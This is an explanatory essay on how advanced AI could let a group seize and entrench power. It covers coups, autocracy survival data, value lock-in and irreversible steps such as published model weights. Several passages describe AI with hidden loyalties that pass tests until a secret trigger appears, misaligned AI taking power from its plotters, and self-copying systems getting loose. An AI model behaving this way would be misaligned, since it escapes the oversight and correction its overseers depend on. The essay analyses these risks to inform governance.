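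A group with exclusive access to the strongest AI would use it to plan, hack or design weapons before anyone else had a comparable defence. The size of its advantage depends on how fast AI is improving. The AI Futures Project estimates that the nearest rival is about a year behind, which at an ordinary pace is a lead of one year's progress. If research ran ten times as fast, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, the same gap would equal ten years of ordinary progress.

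Rival firms and states are the main obstacle to this route. If several developers have systems of similar strength, each can help detect and resist another's attempt. A group might also lose exclusive control of its system if thieves copy the model weights, employees leave for a competitor, or a government demands access. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend spreading data centres, chip production and access to the best AI among many parties, though this conflicts with keeping careful developers ahead.

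Heads of state would start with different advantages from company leaders or foreign powers. They already command the army and can present each step as lawful, so their most natural route is to use AI that is loyal to them. Grzymala-Busse thinks gradual erosion threatens established democracies more than sudden coups do. Elected leaders in Hungary and Turkey attacked the courts, intimidated the press and used parliamentary majorities to pass new laws and constitutions. A leader with loyal AI could do the same, and could also replace uncooperative officials with AI instead of finding thousands of loyal people.

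A company's leaders might have the strongest AI, but they would have no army. The police could arrest them and the government could cut off power to their data centres, so they would need to act either in secret or before the state understood the danger. They could secretly design military AI systems to obey them, and exclusive access to the strongest AI could let them act quickly. They could also make a deal with a head of state, offering AI in exchange for military support. A law that restrains only companies, or only governments, would do little to prevent such a deal.

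A foreign power could steal a model's weights, plant hidden loyalties in AI that another country buys, or use much stronger AI to win a war. When the United States backed the 1953 coup in Iran, it still needed Iranians to carry it out. An occupying power with AI officials and police would need fewer local collaborators, which would make foreign rule easier.

In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that such a coup would also make it easy for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use other people to control them. This might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones could go ahead and lose control of the country to the AI.

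### How autocracies have ended

Dictatorships have usually been temporary, even when they seemed secure. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median was only eight for military regimes and for "personalist" ones, in which one person controls policy and appointments. Individual leaders lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them.

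In this dataset, leaders fall sooner than regimes because a regime ends only when there is a change in the basic rules about who can lead and who influences policy. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) uses a different threshold and counts 925 regimes, including democracies, compared with 487 in Geddes and colleagues' data. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, whereas Djuve and colleagues split it at the British and Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the 1953 coup.

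About a third of autocracies end in a coup and about a quarter in an election, according to Grzymala-Busse's review. The rest end in other ways, including popular uprisings, insurgencies, foreign invasions and rule changes by insiders. Coercion brought down more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60% of those run by a dominant party.

Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied how individual autocrats, rather than whole regimes, lost power, and found that the share ousted by coups fell while the share ousted by revolts rose. The Dish's *It's A Revolutionary Era After All* (2014) reports that coups accounted for as much as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10% in the decade before 2014. Revolts, which include mass protests and strikes, rose from 4% of exits to 12% after the Cold War. They reached one in four between 2010 and 2012, according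 to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*.

A leader's death seldom brings down the regime. Djuve and colleagues examined more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds since 1789, and a leader's natural death was the rarest ending they recorded. In Iran, for example, the basic rules stayed the same when Ali Khamenei succeeded Ruhollah Khomeini. Defeat by another state has ended more regimes, but these defeats peaked around the Napoleonic Wars and the end of the Second World War, so a country that relies on one to remove its dictator may have to wait for a very large war.

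Replacing an autocratic ruler usually does not bring democracy. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies led to a change of regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy. The way a regime ended seems to matter. Fewer than one in five coerced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of endings through elections or changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues caution that they did not control for other differences between the countries, so the gap may not be due to coercion itself.

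### Which exits would AI narrow?

AI would probably do more to prevent coups than any other way of removing a ruler. Plotters have to find each other, keep their plans secret and persuade armed people to join them or stand aside. AI could watch officers' communications, and AI-controlled weapons that obeyed only the ruler would leave the plotters with fewer troops to recruit. But coups may already be less common than older figures suggest, because they are the usual way to change leaders in military regimes, and there are now proportionally fewer of those. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but less than 10% by the time Lawfare published *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*.

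AI could also make a new kind of coup possible. If one set of credentials controlled the army, a security chief who obtained them could take over without recruiting any officers. The new ruler would have the same powers as the old one, so the rest of the population would gain little. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found that military-led regimes last longer when power is concentrated in one person. This suggests that a leader who gained sole control of an army's AI might be hard to remove.

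Revolts work partly by frightening or persuading people inside the regime, and AI could weaken both effects. Police could identify organisers early, and a ruler with machines to disperse crowds would worry less about troops changing sides. Recent evidence suggests that mass protest has lost much of its power even without advanced AI. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) analysed protest campaigns from 1900 to 2019 with a model that allowed their effect to vary over time. Mass mobilisation made autocrats more likely to lose power for most of the twentieth century, but after 2010 the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

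Several familiar explanations don't fit the timing. Protest campaigns grew larger again after 2010, and autocracies that faced them had less physical repression on average than other autocracies. Dahl and colleagues think it more plausible that elites have less reason to desert their rulers, partly because rulers monitor potential challengers and reward loyalty more effectively. They also point to China, where autocrats can now turn for support that does not depend on democratic reform. The existence of rival states therefore doesn't always help people who want to remove a ruler. If protest brings change by leading elites to desert, AI that lets rulers do without those elites would weaken protest further.

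Citizens could also use AI to organise, investigate corruption or translate banned material. Whether that offsets the ruler's advantage depends on access. An open-weight model on a private computer is hard to take away, but a government can cut off a service that runs in a few data centres. Better organisation also doesn't solve the problem that a fully automated security force has no people for citizens to persuade.

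Authoritarian regimes that end through elections or negotiation lead to democracy much more often than those that end in coups, so losing these ways out of authoritarian rule would do disproportionate harm. Rulers usually agree to leave this way when trying to stay in power looks worse. In personalist regimes, 69% of leaders faced exile, prison or death after losing power, so such leaders already have strong reasons to stay. AI that made it easier to keep power without elite support would give them another reason.

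AI would have less effect on the other ways rulers lose power, at least at first. Rulers would still die, though AI might eventually change that, and an AI system built to obey only the ruler could cause a succession crisis if the ruler had not named an heir. The risk of foreign defeat would depend on the balance of power. A state far ahead of its rivals in AI would have little to fear from them, but a state with only second-rate AI might be easier to defeat if its ruler had driven out capable officers.

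As a rough calculation, suppose an autocratic regime has a median life of 14 years and a constant chance of ending, which works out to about 5% a year. If AI prevented all coups and nothing else changed, the median would rise to 21 years. If it also prevented all election defeats, the median would be about 34 years. Both figures may be too high, because opponents who can't stage a coup may try something else. To raise the median to a century, AI would have to prevent about six in seven of all endings. Making one or two ways of ending less likely would therefore prolong autocracy considerably but not permanently, so the argument about lasting capture requires AI that prevents nearly all of them together.

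In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could resist removal by filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime would have no separate supporters to satisfy and no one inside it who might refuse orders.

### What today's AI has done for autocrats

The best evidence on AI and autocracy comes from an older technology, facial recognition, which Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied in China in *AI-tocracy*. They used records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts between 2013 and 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also innovated more.

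These findings describe a loop similar to those that produce path dependence. Unrest leads a government to buy AI, the purchases help suppress unrest and pay for better AI, and the government can buy the improved version. But facial recognition mainly helps police find people. It doesn't replace the police or the officials who direct them, so the study is evidence that AI can weaken protest, but not that it can protect a ruler from a coup.

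AI has not ended protest in China either. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital control has deepened. This doesn't contradict Beraja and colleagues, since AI purchases can keep unrest lower than it would have been while other causes push it up. More incidents also don't mean a greater threat to the government. But even with one of the world's most sophisticated surveillance systems, the Communist Party still treats social stability as a top concern in its internal directives.

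Surveillance also makes mistakes, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that these mistakes hurt rulers politically. False alarms create grievances and overload the police with useless leads, while missed threats give rulers a false sense of security. Suppose a city of 10 million people has 1,000 secret opposition organisers, and a system flags 95% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would find 950 organisers and miss 50, but it would also flag almost 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be organisers.

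Human police would struggle to investigate 100,000 people, but more capable AI might not. If it ran a second check that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 900 organisers and 1,000 innocent people would still be flagged. The large number of false leads is therefore partly a limitation of earlier AI and may not last. Missed organisers are harder to eliminate, because the second check would raise their number to nearly 100, and organisers can learn what the system looks for.

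Newer evidence shows widespread government demand for these tools. A March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria (reported in Global Voices, *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, 2026). The 2026 report from V-Dem, which measures democracy worldwide, counts 92 autocracies and finds that many are becoming more repressive (reported in Fortune, 2026). Neither the spending nor the repression shows that AI has kept a ruler in power who would otherwise have fallen.

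Dictatorships seem to last longer than they used to. According to Democracy Digest, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright estimate that the typical dictatorship lasted about 10 years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since, and they link the increase to digital technology. They measure duration differently from the study that found a median of 14 years. Some of the increase would probably have happened without digital technology, because military regimes, which rarely last long, have become much less common.

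Capture would require a group to move from AI that helps people govern to AI that governs in their place. During that transition, the group would still need human soldiers, engineers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate while the group still depended on them. They would have good reason to refuse, since a ruler who no longer needed them would have little reason to keep paying them. But hidden loyalties or a slow series of lawful steps could keep them from recognising the plan until machines had replaced them.

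## How long could such control last?

A group that ran a country through AI would no longer depend on people who could refuse its orders, but it would still have to keep the AI loyal and its rivals out. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it could do both for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Their argument assumes AI of roughly human ability and has three steps. First, people could store a detailed set of goals indefinitely without losing any information. Second, they could build an institution out of AI systems that competently pursued those goals. Third, if most of the world's major powers jointly created and armed such an institution, it could defend itself for millions of years. This last condition is demanding, because people who had captured only one company or country would first have to defeat the other powers or reach a deal with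 them.

### Storing a goal

Founders usually leave behind a text, which can't cover every situation. No one can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a mind instead, either an AI system that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders or, if that becomes possible, a digital copy of a founder's brain. Officials could start it up centuries later and ask it about situations the founders didn't foresee.

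Digital files decay too, because hardware faults occasionally flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. In the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader called Trammell asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden started from a typical failure rate for computer memory, at which each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. At that rate, a single bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged.

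Suppose the computer keeps five copies of each bit and resets them once a day to whatever value the majority hold. A wrong value takes over only if at least three of the five copies flip on the same day. The probability of that is about 10*p*³, because there are ten ways to choose three copies out of five. The petabyte then has a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without an error. With three copies of each bit, there would be about two million errors over the same period.

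Keeping five such stores in different places would protect against earthquakes and accidental deletion, and would bring the total to 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether this would weaken a civilisation that had to compete with others. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the decision-makers, need so much protection.

The calculation assumes that someone keeps supplying electricity and new hardware, and that the copies fail independently. Majority voting can't catch a mistake that every copy shares.

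### Keeping AI loyal to the goal

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that AI would keep pursuing the stored goal. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its designers intend, a difficulty called the alignment problem. They think this problem would be easier for a dominant institution. It could make do with AI of human ability, accept goals that were close to the intended ones, and ban competing systems, so it could study its own slowly and at great expense. But a group still fighting for dominance would not have that time.

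Even a well-aligned system has to learn about the world, and learning may change what it values. People seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI systems do the same, error correction won't prevent their values from drifting, because the drift comes from correctly processing new experiences rather than from hardware errors.

The proposed remedy is to keep comparing working systems with an original that has not had those experiences. Systems doing routine jobs could frequently be reset to a tested state. Systems that need long experience could work under supervisors with less of it. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each differently and have them compare their conclusions. MacAskill likens this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US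 Constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

Tests can miss disloyalty, however. Multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but finding the primes from their product can be practically impossible. An AI system could therefore behave well until someone showed it the factors of a particular number, a signal its testers could not produce. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising any system that receives such an unusual input, and using tools that inspect its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think these tools would probably become good enough eventually if an institution chose its AI systems partly for being easy to inspect.

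### Preventing disruption

The institution would also have to survive the kinds of events that have ended past governments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine four of these, and classify rebellions by whether the regime's own supporters take part.

| Past cause of instability | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War | A world government, or similar dominance |
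| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of communist states | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI systems that never age |
| New technology and social change | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Having nothing major left to invent, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Rebellion with supporters' help | Soldiers launch a coup or stand aside | Loyal AI in every essential job |
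| Rebellion against supporters' resistance | A revolution defeats the security forces | Overwhelming force and surveillance |

It is unclear how much a ruler's death matters. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, estimated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. His estimate fits the finding by Djuve and colleagues that a leader's natural death rarely ends a regime. Death may matter little now because rulers usually lose power some other way first. If AI blocked coups, revolts and invasions, death would be one of the few ways left for a ruler to lose power, so preventing it would matter far more.

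Foreign countries can also unsettle a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare with.

Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Toby Ord put the risk of one causing human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that rate continued, the average wait would be a million years. The most likely global disasters are asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions that block sunlight and kill crops. AI systems running on nuclear power could keep working through them.

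To deal with human opponents, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. By a rough estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing power has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would drop to about $400 per person a year after 30 years.

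Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle space. People might keep their freedom of speech, because talk alone could not make loyal AI stop serving the institution. They might even keep the right to vote on some matters.

### Successors, borders and settled space

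MacAskill's August 2025 essay describes other ways control could last. Rulers who never died could keep their values in power themselves. Rulers could also design their successors, since most new minds would probably be AI systems and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. MacAskill thinks people living under a future dictatorship would probably support it because its rulers would have designed them to, so the regime would need little surveillance.

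The same technology could freeze values without a dictator. If moral progress depends on children growing up with somewhat different views from their parents, it might stop once parents could choose their children's views. People might also alter themselves, as when a religious believer chooses to become so certain that no later evidence could change their belief.

Technological maturity, the point at which a society has invented everything important, would remove another source of upheaval. Inventions can have effects their inventors did not plan, as when the printing press helped cause the Reformation, but a mature society would face no more surprises of this kind. Growth in knowledge would probably slow before then, as fewer discoveries remained.

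MacAskill also explains how control could last without a single world power. If defending territory became much easier than taking it, each state could keep whatever it had. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found new methods, but at technological maturity there would be none left to find. Space settlement could have the same effect. If nobody can easily conquer a star system, whoever arrives first may keep it indefinitely, and auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time.

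MacAskill calculates that launching small spacecraft at near light speed towards every star system in the Milky Way, and towards other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. He thinks this could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up research, so it may be relevant to decisions about AI even if it seems distant.

### Ten years to secure twenty

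A regime would not need any of this on its first day. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that it could first secure a few decades of control and use them to work towards a few centuries. That would let it spread the cost, improve the technology over time and decide later what to preserve.

MacAskill calls control that sustains itself *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use those 20 to do the same for another 40. They don't need a plan for ruling forever, because each period gives them enough time to prepare for a longer period.

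He gives no probabilities, but for control to be permanent, the risk of failure in each period has to shrink quickly as the periods get longer. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later one is twice as long as the one before, and a regime has a 90% chance of surviving each. It then has a 48% chance of surviving seven periods, or 1,270 years, and a 17% chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to reach a million years. If the risk of failure instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

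Control may be hardest to keep early on, because AI could speed up events as well as help rulers control them. If AI made wars and power shifts happen 100 times as often, a ruler who wanted another 30 years in office would need institutions that could survive 3,000 years of upheaval at today's pace. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see this as a reason for people to seek extreme stability even if they care only about their own lifetimes. Once they had achieved it, extending it further might take little extra effort.

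Entrenchment might begin before anyone has AGI. MacAskill gives the example of the US founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the US reached superintelligence first and built AI institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the very long run without having AI.

### How much might this century settle?

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. For example, if this century's events are equally likely to lead to a set of futures with an average score of 60 or a set with an average score of 40, and each set has a variance of 200, the overall variance is 300 before anyone knows which set it will be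 and 200 afterwards.

Most of the uncertainty therefore remains. The figure also doesn't mean that lock-in has a one-in-three chance. Such a chance would give the same figure if everything were settled under lock-in and nothing without it, but so could a near-certainty that events will settle some things and leave others open.

MacAskill bases the estimate on judgment, not a model, and says he isn't confident that the events he describes will occur. The estimate rests partly on AGI arriving fairly soon. When he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. The estimate also depends on society becoming harder to change. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he compared society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may later set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review on Crooked Timber, treats it as contentious that society is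 malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that rigidity follows.

### Would anyone build it?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that an institution could last millions of years, not that anybody will build one. They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but acknowledge that they can't rule out every source of drift in an AI system's values. Setting aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime willing to give up growth and invention could avoid most occasions for change.

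Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that whether lock-in is feasible matters less than how much would be lost. If the only way to lock in a set of values meant giving up 99% of what the future could be worth, few people who cared about those values would want to do it. But a ruler who cared mainly about staying in power might accept that loss, so the objection applies less to capture than to lock-in by idealists.

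One argument that lock-in will eventually happen is that small annual chances add up. A society with a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it can't leave has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), reasons similarly that an open society would keep having chances to become closed, and once closed might never reopen. But the annual chance could fall. If it halved every century, the total chance would never exceed about 18%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would answer that a society that had made lock-in so unlikely must already have stabilised itself in some way.

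People in power might also choose to keep their options open. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could reflect at length or hand power back, but he thinks a dictator may well want to stay in power indefinitely. He also thinks a dictator would be less likely to reflect at length, because nobody could make them listen to opposing views. A group of rulers might disagree about what to preserve, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think agreeing would be harder than finding the resources to maintain stability. But rivals who distrust each other could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise, so a permanent settlement could come from a treaty as well as from a conquest.

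AI might not choose to keep power. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examined the leading defences of this thesis and concluded that none establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that the institution's goals include keeping its dominance. That assumption is safe if a ruler deliberately builds in that goal. Thorstad's objection matters more for AI whose designers did not intend it to keep power.

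### Could its values stay fixed?

Wei Dai also described how an institution's values could change without anyone noticing. Suppose a civilisation has committed itself to maximising pleasure, and one of its AI systems finds a persuasive argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a reasoning flaw that all the civilisation's AI systems share, so the fresh copies of the original AI would approve the design. The civilisation would then start filling the world with something other than pleasure.

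Finnveden broadly agreed that this is an open problem for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values. But he replied that a civilisation that cared only about stability could be "unreasonably conservative", restricting most AI systems to narrow jobs and letting none of them do philosophy. Wei Dai doubted that this would work, because using a new technology safely often requires answers to philosophical questions. A regime might therefore have to choose between remaining unchanged and remaining competent, though one without rivals could stagnate and still survive.

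The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), is more sceptical that immortality leads to stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots". These examples suggest that a long life isn't enough to keep values stable, but none of those organisations could restart its founders and ask them to inspect its current members. We still don't know whether that check would work on minds that keep learning.

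A third reader, Michael Plant, noticed a tension between fearing permanent control by AI institutions and fearing that nobody can align AI. Finnveden replied that alignment may be solvable with enough time but still be unsolved when people deploy dangerous systems. In that case, he and his co-authors expect misaligned AI to take over, so no human ruler would gain lasting control, but the public would not be in charge either.

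### Could rivals keep the future open?

Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this century could be the most important in history, partly because of lock-in, which he later named as one of the two weakest points in his case. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, including death, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor. Competition between societies is the exception, because a government with complete control at home might still face attack from abroad.

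He describes three ways military competition might end. A developer with a lead of a few months could gain the equivalent of centuries of technological progress and dominate everyone else. The major powers could divide up space and agree not to attack each other. Or settlements in space could prove easy to defend.

Hanson rejects the first of these. He argues that immortal beings could go on competing, and that MacAskill's fear of a takeover depends on one AI system improving so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world combined. Hanson has long doubted this will happen. In his later essay, MacAskill relies on a less extreme scenario, in which growth keeps accelerating until a country's or alliance's modest lead becomes decisive. They disagree largely about how fast AI will improve and how quickly others can copy it.

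Finnveden conceded in the comments that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. He still sees a non-trivial chance that one institution will dominate, that several powers will agree on a stable compromise, or that several powers will each make themselves secure.

Continued competition could also limit which futures remain possible. Karnofsky suggests that it could favour the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings until they filled the galaxy. That outcome would be predictable and hard to escape, even though no ruler had planned it.

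Hanson's most practical objection is to MacAskill's remedies. MacAskill wants society to reflect for a long time before making permanent choices, and his book considers international rules, similar to anti-trust law, to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to enforce such rules could itself freeze society's values, and guesses that values would converge much faster under it than under open competition. MacAskill shares some of the worry about premature decisions. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he warned that fixing today's best guesses forever could preserve errors that nobody can yet see.

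### Decades may be enough

Control for millions of years requires AI that can do every essential job and keep the same goals however long it keeps learning, rulers who never give up power, and no rival able to remove them. Rulers could keep control for 50 years with much less, and without immortality, technological maturity or perfect data storage. AI has to replace enough of the people who could refuse orders, but engineers can correct it if its goals drift. Foreign powers have to believe that intervening would do them too much harm, and the rulers have to want to stay in power, as rulers usually do.

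By the earlier rough calculation for autocratic regimes, AI would have to prevent 72% of endings to raise their median life from 14 years to 50. Raising it to a million years would be much harder, because AI would have to prevent all but about one ending in 70,000.

Yet a government that discounts future losses in the usual way has almost as much reason to avoid the shorter period of control. If capture causes a country the same loss every year, the first 50 years account for about 86% of the present value of a permanent loss, at the 4% discount rate that Acemoglu and Lensman use. If the annual loss grows by 2.6% a year, the first 50 years account for about half.

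A regime that falls after 50 years is not irreversible in the strongest sense, so anyone who relies on the weaker claim has to weigh capture against other damage that takes decades to repair. People who do not discount the distant future have more reason to care whether control could last for millions of years. But if MacAskill is right about escape velocity, they too would have to act early, before a regime had used its first ten secure years to obtain the next twenty.

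## Which steps in AI development are hard to take back?

Developers and governments are already taking steps that they may not be able to reverse, even though nobody has yet captured powerful AI. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett asks whether the major governments could still stop people from building more advanced AI if they came to believe it was too dangerous. A step that does no direct harm can still matter because it takes that choice away.

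The ratings are Barnett's own judgments. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI, so he may be quicker than others to call a step irreversible.

### Fifteen ways to lose the choice

Barnett has in mind a limit on training, under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and inspect one another. Training is the easiest stage to control because it can take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a finished model can run on a few.

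He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help build a model that could, or do either after someone modified it. His fifteen pathways fall into four groups.

| Group | What happens | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing AI chips spread too widely for governments to track | Difficult |
| Hardware | Chip production spreads to many more factories or countries | Difficult |
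| Hardware | Someone finds ways to defeat the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Training limits | Developers learn to train one model across many small clusters | Difficult |
| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving, so training needs less computing power | Almost impossible |
| Training limits | New methods need far less training, or gain ability by running a model for longer | Almost impossible |
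| Training limits | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone publishes or steals its weights | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | An AI system that can run and copy itself without people gets loose | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
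| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| Politics | States refuse international inspections | Reversible |
| Politics | Governments are unwilling to punish violations | Reversible |
| Politics | War breaks out, or AI development spreads to more countries | Difficult |

Three of the four reversible pathways are political. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, so states that refuse inspections of AI today might agree to them later.

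But a reversible step can lead to a permanent one, so its rating can understate the harm of taking it. Barnett marks eight of the pathways as possible direct causes of someone training a catastrophically dangerous model, and he rates two of these, refusing inspections and defeating chip monitoring, as reversible. A government that refused inspections for five years could then change its mind, but any dangerous model trained in those years would still exist.

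The definition of a dangerous model is also so broad that some of the ratings are hard to apply. Barnett would let people keep using existing AI systems, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. Yet developers already use AI in their research, and it is unclear how much help counts as "substantial". He acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early.

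### Published weights

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. At first people could use it only through services that Moonshot could have switched off. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4, and the company then published them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot had twelve days to change its mind. Now it can take down the files, but it can't delete copies other people have made. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to download on a gigabit connection.

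Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. That was still well above the previous model's 33%. Moonshot's account was unusually frank for a model launch, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

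That earlier score matters because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 much further, and Kimi K3's weights were already public. A model can evidently become much more dangerous after its weights are published. Few people could afford to repeat Moonshot's training, but another large company or a state could. A developer deciding whether to publish a model can test what it does now, but cannot test everything that others might later train it to do.

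Open models are a few months behind closed ones. For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. When their weights were released, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3.

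Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model was six to seven months behind on hacking skills. All these comparisons start from the day a closed model went on sale, but its developer may have had an equally strong model privately for some time before that.

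If the gaps between closed and open models stay this size, a dangerous skill that appears in a closed model today will, within about two to seven months, also be in open weights that nobody can recall, unless every leading open developer removes the skill or withholds its model. A government that learns about dangers by watching how people use closed models has roughly that long to act on what it finds.

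Barnett's rating is therefore right about any single model, but each new release is a separate decision. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and a later government could decide differently about later models. Old weights also matter less as better models appear. This helps protect against hacking, because defenders can use newer AI to find and fix the flaws that an old model could exploit. It would help less against a model that could explain how to make a biological weapon, since the instructions would still work. Publication also helps guard against capture, because it gives more people access to strong AI.

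### Proving that a model is gone

A developer that keeps its weights secret can delete them, but it may be unable to prove that it has. Training spreads many copies of a model across different chips and saves earlier versions. Even a tamper-proof log of all these copies might not be enough, because someone with access to the chips could recover the weights by measuring side effects of the computation, such as power use. This would be easier for the developer than for any outside thief. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

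Deletion orders can still be useful within one country. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. A company that lies to a regulator risks heavy penalties, and its employees might report it. One leftover copy of Everalbum's models would also have done little harm. But no court can force rival states to comply, and a state might decide that keeping a single hidden copy of a very powerful model is worth the risk of getting caught.

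Suppose a model takes 10,000 chips to train and 10 to run. Before anyone has trained it, inspectors only need to look for clusters of about 10,000 chips. Afterwards they have to look for clusters of about 10, even if the developer has deleted every copy of the model, because they can't be sure that it has. This is why Barnett thinks governments should prevent the training of such models instead of trying to contain them later.

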